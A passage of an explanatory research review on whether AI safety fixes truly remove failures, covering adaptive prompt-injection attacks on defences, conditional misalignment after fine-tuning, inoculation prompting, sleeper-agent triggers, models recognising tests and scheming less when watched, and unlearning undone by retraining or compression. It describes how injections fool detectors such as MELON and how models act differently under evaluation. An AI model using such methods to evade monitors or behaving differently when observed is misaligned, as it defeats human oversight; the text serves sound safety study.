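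Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with the prompting defences and without them. This suggests that the route was unchanged, since closing it should have forced attackers to find another. The query counts for Gemini also suggest this. The search needed a median of 13 queries with no defence and 14 with either prompting defence, and if the delimiters had closed the easiest way in, finding another should usually have taken longer. But the paper reports the similarity in attack types in one sentence, without counts for each condition. The GPT-5 Mini results also fit an unchanged route less well, because Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. With about 80 tasks, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of that size. Spotlighting may have made the same route harder to use on this model, or closed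 one of several.

Detectors leave the route inside the model in place, so an adaptive attack tests only whether the detector catches attacks that use it. The attacks that succeed can still look quite different from earlier ones. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless summarising task and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. Once the attack search had a description of this check, it soon found injections that give one instruction for the real task and another for a summary. The agent was still obeying text it had retrieved, so a new type of attack is not by itself evidence of a new route.

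Defences that alter the model are harder to judge. In most attempts against the trained defences, the reinforcement-learning attacker impersonated a system-level message. If this kind of attack had worked just as often on the same models before defence training, that would be good evidence that the training left the route unchanged. If it had been rare before and common afterwards, the training might have closed one route and pushed attackers onto another.

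A developer could settle much of this with three measurements. The first is to run the same search, with the same budget, against the model before and after the intervention. The second is to sort the successful attacks by type. The third, and most direct, is to run a search restricted to the type of attack that the intervention was meant to stop. If the restricted search still succeeds, the route has survived for that class of inputs. If it fails while an unrestricted search succeeds with attacks that were rare before, a second route becomes the better explanation. Replaying the new attacks on the original model would also help, but it cannot settle which explanation is right, because an attack that works on both versions might use a second route that was already open before the intervention.

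Zhang and colleagues ran something close to a restricted search. Their optimiser could reword a pop-up but had to keep its theme, such as a sign-in prompt or a request for permission, and could not change the user's task or where the button led. SnapGuard's rate therefore rose from 15.9% to 80.6% within the same class of attack.

He and colleagues offer a way to sort attacks that does not depend on wording. A language model writes a short description of the strategy behind each injection, and a mathematical procedure reduces these descriptions to 32 basic strategies. A judge model then scores how completely the basic strategies explain a new attack. He and colleagues used the score to make their training attacks more varied. A developer could instead build the list from attacks that worked before a repair and check how well it explains those that work afterwards. A low score would still need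 confirmation from experiments on the model itself, because the method describes texts and several strategies can exploit one internal mechanism.

### When the adaptive attack fails

An adaptive attack can fail because the route is closed or because the attacker was not good enough. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with human competition participants on the 29 tasks that both attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of the tasks, and at least one participant succeeded on every task. A developer relying on the search alone would have recorded about nine of the 29 as safe. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people had separate tries and the search had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 tasks. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

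Stopping an attacker's training too early can also make a defence look robust when it isn't. Against Data Sentinel, a defence that plants a secret key and checks whether the model can still repeat it, the reinforcement-learning attacker's first attempts were simple and all scored badly. Midway through training it found a few partial successes, then refined them into an attack that worked.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is failing because of a problem with its own search. A simpler attack may do better than a more powerful one, or random guessing may find successes that the optimiser misses. The success rate may also fail to rise when the attacker can make larger changes to the image, or stay below 100% even when those changes are unlimited. Most of these signs from image attacks have a counterpart for language models, and the results of He and colleagues show two of them.

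Two results suggest that the adaptive attackers were weak. All 40 cases had been chosen because a fixed attack could succeed on them, yet the best adaptive method succeeded on only 57.5% of them with no defence present. Five of the six adaptive methods succeeded on only 17.5% to 35% of these vulnerable cases, while the best fixed attack succeeded on 46.2% of the full set of 420. He and colleagues' version of the search used a model with 4 billion parameters to rewrite its attempts and stopped at 200 queries, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and allowed 800. That may partly explain why attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded in 25% of cases in one study and 96% in the other, although the underlying models also differed. The 41.8% average therefore probably underestimates what a capable attacker could achieve on those 40 cases.

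The same doubt applies to any defence that holds up under these attacks, including the one He and colleagues propose, for which the highest adaptive rate on Qwen3-4B was 7.5%. A low adaptive rate is stronger evidence if the same attacker, with the same budget, breaks the undefended model nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on their attack pages, and its compromise rate fell from 87.0% to 0%. The 87.0% is the rate for the original, fixed pages, so the 0% appears to be a static result too and still needs an adaptive test. The retrained detector also flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups, compared with 1.1% before, which suggests that it had mostly learned to flag pop-ups in general.

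### Are the attackers' budgets realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who has a lot of computing power and knows how the defence works. A developer may reasonably object that few real attackers fit this description. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, rather than how hard it is to break, and that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not comparable to encryption.

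The objection is a good reason not to read a 96% success rate under search as a prediction that 96% of ordinary attackers will succeed. The competition's success rates per submission show how far apart the two figures can be. The objection is much weaker when the question is whether the route survives, because an input that took a million attempts to find demonstrates the failure as well as one found by luck.

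Successful searches also needed modest numbers of queries, with a median between 13 and 110 for every combination of model and defence on the AgentDojo tasks. Zhang and colleagues allowed ten queries. Their attack pages, developed against one agent, also worked without further adjustment on agents built on two other models behind the same defences, with average success rates of 84.1% and 94.7% on the browser-reading versions. An attacker can therefore search on a private copy and send the real target only the finished attack, which makes query limits less of an obstacle than they seem.

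The assumptions about the attacker's access are easier to dispute. The search against detectors received each detector's confidence score, which a deployed product would normally hide. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate was 76% without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it. Even 76% is far above the near-zero rates in static tests, and the competition's participants had no description of the defences either.

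A defence can also make attacks take more queries without removing the failure route. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the median number of queries from 58 to 110, but the search still succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 75% with no defence.

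## Can training leave the failure in place for contexts the tests do not contain?

An adaptive search looks for hostile inputs that still make a repaired model fail. The model can also fail on ordinary inputs if they resemble the data it learned the bad behaviour from.

The clearest evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow fault damaged models' behaviour in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

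In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of lowering the rate of misaligned answers: mixing benign examples into the harmful data, training on benign examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which changes the prompts in the harmful data. Each could bring the rate on standard questions close to zero, but each left conditional misalignment, which is misaligned behaviour that appears only when the context contains certain cues, often from the training data.

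The standard test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do if it ruled the world. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question, had a language model score them, and discarded the incoherent ones. They then asked the same questions with a cue added. In the notation of the first section, a cue raises r, the chance that an input activates the route, so the second test can show whether h is still high.

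### Mixing in benign data

In the main mixing experiment, the training data combined insecure code with ordinary helpful answers in varying proportions. The cue was a system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation) to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string. It did not mention security or harm.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard questions | GPT-4o, with the cue | GPT-4.1, standard questions | GPT-4.1, with the cue |
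|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who relied on the standard questions would have seen almost no misaligned answers, even from a model whose training data was 90% insecure code. With the cue present, cutting that share to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by only about a ninth. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same system prompt, so the unusual format alone doesn't produce misaligned answers or cause the judge to mislabel aligned ones.

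Other reminders of programming, such as a note that the user was a Python programmer, had a similar effect. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, whether the harmful data was insecure code or bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner, which real users often make.

A second mixing experiment used harmful and benign examples that differed in a single feature. The researchers generated recipes in which fish dishes contained something poisonous and all other dishes were safe. After training on a mix with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed the setting of three of those questions to a fishing trip, a seafood dinner and the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 8.7%, 1.4% and 4.3% of the time, respectively. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test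 of factual honesty, matched that of the original GPT-4o. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave some misaligned answers to the standard questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned.

A tester who knew about the recipes could guess this cue, but one with only the finished model would have little reason to ask about fishing trips.

### Benign training afterwards

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment will probably try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning models on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With a coding system prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher than without it.

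A small amount of misalignment remained. Three separately trained models each gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, so 0.41% is roughly ten answers out of 2,400. In the checkpoint that the paper shows in detail, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. Some misalignment also remained when the cue was present in tests on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and in tests with a different set of benign examples. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it persisted after training on about 43,000 benign examples. Even so, later training came much closer to removing the failure than mixing did, at least for cues related to code.

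A larger experiment left far more of the failure in place. Dubiński and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic on models that had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

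*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Reward hacking appeared fairly reliably, but the wider misalignment varied between models and runs, and in one setting GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned. Where misalignment did appear, its rate depended heavily on the test. One run of Olmo 7B misbehaved in 65% of trials of a test about framing a colleague, but in only 2.5% of answers to questions like those of Betley and colleagues.

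### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the harmful training examples that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, such as a statement that exploiting the grader is allowed. The model can then produce the behaviour by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to change in general. The developer omits the instruction when the model is deployed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic had begun to use it in training Claude.

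The method has an obvious risk, because it teaches the model to connect an instruction with the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues examined this with a dataset that gives GPT-4.1 a hidden persona. It contains 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, all sharing an unusual formatting instruction, among about 3,000 benign examples. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The researchers trained ten models this way and excluded one in which the method had failed. They then asked each model its name, with the formatting instruction present:

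| System prompt during the test | Models trained without inoculation | Models trained with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% answer "Hitler" | at most 1% in seven models |
| Be funny when role-playing | 69% | from 0% to 90%, depending on the model |
| The inoculation prompt itself | 0% | nearly 100% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. The same sentence suppressed the persona in ordinary models and brought it out in inoculated ones, so the inoculation training must have created the link. The training also raised the failure rate with that sentence present above the original 31%. The middle row is harder to interpret. The request to be funny more than doubled the rate in models that had never been inoculated, so inoculation can't explain all of its effect on the inoculated ones.

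Instructions with the opposite meaning, such as telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back at substantial rates. The effect was much weaker on the eight standard questions, where inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt, compared with 11% for ordinary models without a system prompt.

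A different inoculation prompt, which asked for the kind of answer a well-known twentieth-century person might give, produced a narrower trigger. The persona then disappeared in every model when it was run without a system prompt, and returned only with the same instruction or a close paraphrase. Dubiński and colleagues present the two prompts as examples of a range of outcomes and do not claim that either is typical.

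Researchers inoculated eight GPT-4.1 models by telling them, while training them on insecure code, that they were malicious. The models later gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts that asked for honesty or truth-seeking. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code did so under the same prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar problem when an invented word was used instead of an ordinary instruction. Every system prompt that used the word without negating it raised misalignment, and prompts that negated it often did too, because the models had learned to respond to the word more than to the meaning of the sentence. The size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

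### How much the method of training matters

These experiments are small and artificial. Those by Dubiński and colleagues all use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, while companies also train their models extensively by reinforcement learning. The results also differ between models. When the training data presented the insecure code as teaching material, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to questions with a classroom framing 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

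In the experiments above, the models learned from answers that other models or people had written. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning that a model learns from its own answers. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. After training on another model's answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies to the standard questions 21.6% of the time when it saw that prompt again. Training on its own answers instead lowered the rate to 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts no longer had any effect. On-policy training also substantially helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

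Written reasoning in the training data seems to help too. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% in the original experiment and 3.1% when the training answers included the reasoning that led to them. However, most of that difference may have another cause, because the rate was already 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning from the same answers but kept the empty markers around it. Only the further drop to 3.1% isolates the effect of the reasoning itself.

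Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmful data makes a model behave worse in general, and worse still when a prompt shares features with that data. In the original work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when questions resembled coding tasks, before any intervention. On this account, the interventions remove much of the general effect but less of the conditional one.

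According to the paper, all three interventions are still useful because they often eliminate misalignment when cues are absent and, in most of the experiments, reduce it when cues are present. Their value depends on how often the cue appears in use. A model that misbehaves only on questions about fishing will harm few people, but if the cue is a coding context, it will come up constantly.

### Triggers that survive safety training

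Researchers already knew that safety training can miss behaviour tied to a trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a particular feature appeared in the input and then pursued a harmful aim. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. In the notation, the training had lowered r for inputs that resembled the trigger but did not change h for the trigger itself.

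The later experiments weaken the objection that nobody would build such a model except for research, because their triggers came from ordinary features of the data, such as a code template or a subject like fish. No one chose these features as triggers. The triggers are also less exact than a planted password, since a paraphrase or even a negation can work. This makes a user more likely to set one off by accident, but it also gives a tester who searches widely a better chance of finding one.

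Once developers know the trigger, they can train against it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) takes inoculated models, puts the inoculation prompt back, and trains them to answer as they would without it. The paper also tests paraphrases and unrelated system prompts. That check is necessary because a model could learn to ignore one sentence and still respond to similar ones. The method requires a known trigger, but Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could guess the triggers without knowing the harmful data. They suggest making the standard tests as broad as possible, or using tools that look for unintended behaviour arising from the structure of the training data.

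Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that unknown misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely and that the expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular contexts is low. It also lists the possibility that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### The test as a context

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which is true in every safety test and ideally never in real use. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate will be low even though it can still fail in real use.

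*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two ways training could leave a failure in place outside the tests. A model may depend on features of tests by accident, as the fine-tuned models depended on a Python template. Or it may behave differently in tests because doing so serves different objectives in different contexts. Neither requires the model to be certain it is being tested, because any feature that is more common in tests than in real use can be enough.

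This possibility makes one of the largest reported drops in misbehaviour harder to interpret. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, in which a model secretly does something it should not. They had trained two models to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. It also says that rare but serious failures remained, and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have influenced the results.

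How much could awareness explain? If w is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, f₁ its failure rate in those runs, and f₀ its failure rate in the others, then

measured rate = w × f₁ + (1 − w) × f₀

Suppose that o3's training only made the model recognise more tests, and that recognition always prevents covert actions. If the trained model recognised the test in half of the runs, the covert-action rate would fall from 13% to no lower than 6.5%. To explain the whole drop to 0.4%, recognition would have to occur in at least 97% of runs, which is a demanding requirement. Less frequent recognition could still make the published rate too low for unrecognised tests. If the trained model recognised the test in 80% of runs and never acted covertly in those, its covert-action rate in the rest would be 2%, five times the published figure.

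Signs that models know they are being tested have increased since then. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as their reinforcement learning progressed, even though the training was aimed at capabilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had already declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of extreme scenarios. The model remarked so often that it was in a test that the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

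Anthropic's investigators examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states as well as what it wrote, and a judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings tied the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that the system card includes almost no information about the size or even the direction of the effect on behaviour. The 43% figure alone doesn't show whether the measured failure rates should be adjusted upwards or downwards.

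It isn't obvious whether models will behave better in tests or in real use. OpenAI's researchers tested whether six models respected warnings when acting as agents, and compared the results with similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

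Models' beliefs about what the test measured may explain the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to injected instructions, perhaps because a warning in the material then looked like something to ignore. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concludes that awareness of being tested can make a test overstate or understate misbehaviour. It adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test kept some value for comparing models, although its cases only approximately matched real ones.

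### Showing that awareness causes the good behaviour

A model that remarks that it is in a test and behaves well may be behaving well for some other reason. A contrived scenario may be easy to recognise as a test and may also, separately, make the right action easy to see. The same doubt applies to the 61.3% and 22.8% figures, because the runs were not randomly assigned to one guess or the other. The runs with correct guesses may have had clearer warnings.

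The most direct remedy is to change what the model believes about the test while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi) notes that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, so the experiment supplies a little of what the system card lacks.

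The comparison with Fable 5.1 makes it unlikely that adding a line lowers the rate regardless of what the line says. But this line both revealed a test and hinted that the test was about behaviour, and the OpenAI results suggest that the hint may matter more. A line announcing a speed benchmark would help separate the two effects. The experiment also covers only one environment and represents a couple of days' work, and the author calls it very tentative.

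Making a model aware that it is being evaluated can show that this awareness is able to suppress a failure. To show that awareness explains a low failure rate, researchers have to remove it and see whether failures increase. They can try to remove it by telling the model that the situation is real, but the effect depends on the wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a particular marker when it takes a prompt to be an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, while telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

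Such statements can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which researchers told each of ten models to follow a rule, adding either that its answers might be monitored or that they might not be. Compliance differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The rules for different values were worded differently, so the study could not fully separate the effect of a value from that of its wording. A model might also take the absence of monitoring as a hint that the rule is unimportant.

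Researchers can weaken a model's internal representation of being tested instead of telling it anything. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, which it had described as having a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, comparable to its predecessor's. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the change modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same pattern, with little effect on deception or power-seeking.

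This is better evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that awareness accounts for part of the good behaviour in misuse tests. Anthropic offers two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests indicate. Or suspecting a test may be one of the ways the model recognises a malicious request, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real one. Records of real use could test the second interpretation by showing whether this suspicion also appears, and reduces the model's cooperation, when real users make harmful requests.

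Experiments that change internal activations need their own controls. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that strengthening features related to flattery in GPT-OSS-20B raised measured evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. A result from one set of features therefore doesn't show that those features are the only cause. Strong changes can also damage a model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings, and a judge could easily mistake a damaged answer for a change in values. In Opus 4.6, changing activations reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested more than its unspoken awareness, so the observed failures may understate what a fully unaware model would do.

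For a safety intervention, the comparison also has to include the model before the repair. The developer would run the same tasks on both versions, once normally and once with the model's awareness of being tested reduced, and confirm that the reduction worked equally well on both. If the repaired model's advantage mostly disappears when awareness is low, the repair depended on recognising tests. If the advantage remains, awareness doesn't explain it, though another untested cue still could.

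## Does the failure come back after retraining or compression?

The tests so far changed only the inputs. A tester can also change the repaired model slightly, by training it a little more or storing its weights less precisely, and see whether the old behaviour returns. Much of this research concerns machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without training a new one from scratch.

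Unlearning is a good test case because its stated aim is to remove knowledge from a model. A developer who trains a model to refuse questions about poisons may accept that it still knows the answers, but one who has to delete someone's private data needs the model to no longer hold it. The result is also easy to score. The experimenter counts correct answers about the facts to remove (the forget set) and about some facts the model should keep (the retain set). Accuracy on the forget set is analogous to an attack-success rate. If it falls to zero, the model may have lost the facts, or it may only have stopped giving them in answer to the test questions.

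Researchers already suspected that training hides knowledge instead of removing it. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues studied how preference training, which shows a model pairs of better and worse answers, makes it less toxic. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as evidence that such training changes the weights only minimally and leaves the unwanted knowledge dormant. Also in 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a test in which an attacker retrains the model on some of the unlearned facts to see whether others come back.

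### How a relearning test works

In a relearning test, a tester briefly retrains a model to see how fast a suppressed behaviour or piece of knowledge returns. The tester first decides what counts as recovery, such as reciting a memorised string with 90% probability. They then choose the data, retrain the model, and count the steps (single updates of the weights) or tokens (word fragments of training text) it needs to recover.

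The retraining data determines what a recovery can show. Retraining on the target facts is the most direct attack, but the model may just be learning them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by keeping the test facts out of the retraining data. Suppose a model has unlearned the birthplaces of 100 people, and the tester teaches it ten of them again. Those ten contain no information about the other ninety, so if the model recalls those ninety as well, it probably still held them. Retraining on unrelated data, such as general instructions and answers, shows whether ordinary later training can accidentally reverse the unlearning.

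The tester should also give the same retraining to two comparison models. One is the original model, without unlearning. Sondej and colleagues used this control on a test of hazardous biology, where the original scored 43.5% after retraining. An unlearned model that ends near 43.5% has gained nothing lasting from the procedure. The other is a model that never had the knowledge, which shows how much the retraining can teach by itself, including how to guess well. If the accuracies after identical retraining are A_u for the unlearned model, A_o for the original and A_n for the one that never had the knowledge, a rough estimate of the share that survived is

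s = (A_u − A_n) / (A_o − A_n)

With A_u = 60%, A_o = 90% and A_n = 35%, the estimate is 25/55, or about 45%. Without the A_n control, a tester might compare 60% with 90% and conclude that two thirds of the knowledge had survived.

### Facts that return without being taught

*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied six existing unlearning methods to two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The target facts, called the forget set, were about celebrities, such as their country of origin, and the models had learned them during their original training. Before unlearning, Llama answered 91.9% of the forget set correctly. Afterwards, the reported accuracy was 0% for every method. The researchers then retrained each model either on 1,000 unrelated instructions or on a tenth of the forget set, testing it in the second case on the remaining facts.

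| Unlearning method | Llama, 10% of forget set | Llama, unrelated data | Qwen, 10% of forget set | Qwen, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 15.3% | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 23.8% |
| KLUE | 57.1% | 28.3% | 33.3% | 22.7% |
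| SSIUU (new in the paper) | 14.8% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the target answers less likely, and gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on the retain set. DPO and NPO adapt preference training. RMU pushes the model's activations on the target topic towards a random direction. KLUE comes from the paper that introduced the test questions.

Zero is probably the wrong baseline for these figures, which Yang and colleagues take as proof that the unlearning was shallow. They stopped the unlearning when accuracy reached 33%, which appears to be the score for guessing among three options. The 0% may mean that the models had learned to avoid the right answers, or that the test counted only facts they got wrong after unlearning. In both cases, a model that had lost the facts and was guessing would score about 33%. Against that baseline, retraining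 on unrelated instructions brought back nothing detectable in Llama, and only gradient ascent shows a clear recovery in Qwen. Retraining on other forgotten facts has a stronger effect, with four of the six methods rising well above 33% on Llama and three on Qwen. If A_n is 33% and A_o is 91.9%, about 60% of the knowledge survived gradient ascent on Llama. That estimate may rest on few questions, since 13 correct answers out of 19 would give the reported 68.42%.

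Yang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activation. The product is positive if the neuron pushes the model towards the answer and negative if it pushes the model away. In most cases, unlearning increased the negative contributions by more than it reduced the positive ones, whereas erasing a fact should reduce the positive ones. They call the neurons that took on this opposing role "spurious unlearning neurons". On their account, the neurons that carry the fact are still largely intact, and later training brings the fact back by disturbing the ones that oppose it.

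They tested this account by adding a penalty to gradient difference that discourages growth in negative contributions. This method, SSIUU, cut recovery on the held-out facts from 48.1% to 14.8% on Llama and from 27.8% to 4.8% on Qwen. But when they retrained Qwen on 30% of the forget set, recovery under SSIUU rose to 29.4%. Recovery under NPO also stayed below the guessing level on Llama without any such penalty, so opposing neurons are unlikely to be the only factor in whether a fact returns.

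### Why rounding can undo an edit

Developers often compress a model before release by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, scaled to suit its part of the network, and the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, argue that this rounding tends to reverse unlearning because gradient-based methods spread a small change over billions of weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, they put the typical change at about 0.000001 per weight, while the smallest gap between neighbouring 4-bit values is about 0.00084.

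Suppose a weight of 0.010000 lies between two permitted values, 0.00980 and 0.01064. Unlearning moves it to 0.010001. Both numbers round to 0.00980, so compression discards the edit. A weight rounds differently after the edit only if the change carries it past the midpoint between two permitted values. If weights are spread evenly across the gap, the chance of this is roughly

size of the change / size of the gap = 0.000001 / 0.00084 ≈ 0.0012

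or about one in 840. Nearly all the weights of the compressed, unlearned model are therefore the same as those of the compressed original. The few that do cross a midpoint move by a whole gap, hundreds of times further than the edit moved them, so part of the edit's effect may survive.

The measured recovery was partial. After compression, models that had undergone gradient-based unlearning regained up to 5 percentage points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, according to the paper's summary, or 6 to 7 points, according to its introduction. The paper also cites a 2025 study that reported up to 83% recovery under 4-bit compression. The size of the effect depends on the method and the measure, and given the smaller figures, the claim that unlearning generally fails under compression seems too strong.

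However, compression has an advantage over retraining as evidence about what remains in the weights. It uses no training text, so it cannot teach the model anything. If accuracy rises by more than the random effect of rounding would explain, the information was already in the weights. A 5-point rise on the standard set of 1,273 biology questions is about 64 more correct answers, more than sampling error would usually produce.

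Passing the test is weaker evidence of removal. Sadhu and colleagues found that methods based on preferences, or on restricting updates to directions that spare other knowledge, often survived compression because they had hardly changed the model. In a sweep of 94 experiments, these methods lowered accuracy on the forget set by an average of only 1.6 points, so compression had almost nothing to restore.

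A developer can also pass by making larger edits. The paper's method, MANSU, first locates the layers with the largest causal effect on the target answers. It changes only about 3.2% of the model's weights and enlarges any change that is too small to survive rounding. Accuracy on the biology questions fell by a further 4 points after compression. But a large enough edit that merely blocks the knowledge would also survive, so this result shows that the edit is durable, but not whether it removed the knowledge or only blocked it.

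### A secret that came back in one step

A small experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) seems to give a much simpler answer, that retraining can bring the failure back quickly. The researchers trained a toy language model with about 810,000 parameters until it completed a made-up numerical code with a probability of 1.000. Editing one attention head reduced that probability to 0.0001 and barely affected the model's other predictions. They then trained the edited model on the code itself, and the probability passed 0.90 after one step. Edits to other parts of the network took two or three steps to reverse.

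Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret which returns in one step of retraining "was not removed". The table behind this claim also lists two steps for the unedited model. That figure can't be a learning time, because the unedited model already recited the code almost perfectly before retraining began. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the edited model learned the code faster than the original. The paper doesn't explain the two steps, but the first update could have briefly disturbed the model's recall.

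The test needed a comparison with a model that never knew the code, but it didn't include one. Recovery in one step would be strong evidence that the code had survived if such a model needed 100 steps to learn it, but would mean little if it needed three, because a short string is easy to learn when it is the only training example. Elsewhere in the paper, Rupa and Andy built a network that would have worked for this comparison. It had the same design as the model under test and was trained on the same opening words, but with a new random continuation each time, so it never stored a fixed string.

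A second test did include a control, a model with random weights. Both models were retrained for 50 steps on background text that never contained the code. The edited model's probability of producing the code stayed below 0.0026, and the control's stayed below 0.016, so on this test the edited model looked no different from one that had never seen the code. The two experiments leave the question open, because the only one that showed recovery lacked the right control.

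Rupa and Andy also report that a probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's activations) could still distinguish the code from a decoy with 100% accuracy after the edit, but they note that a probe tested on a single string reaches 100% by construction. They also report that, in a model with 70 million parameters, a probe trained on text memorised during pretraining recognised a secret added by later fine-tuning no better than chance. Planted and naturally learned knowledge may therefore be stored differently, so a relearning result for one may not hold for the other.

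### Comparing against a model that hardly saw the subject

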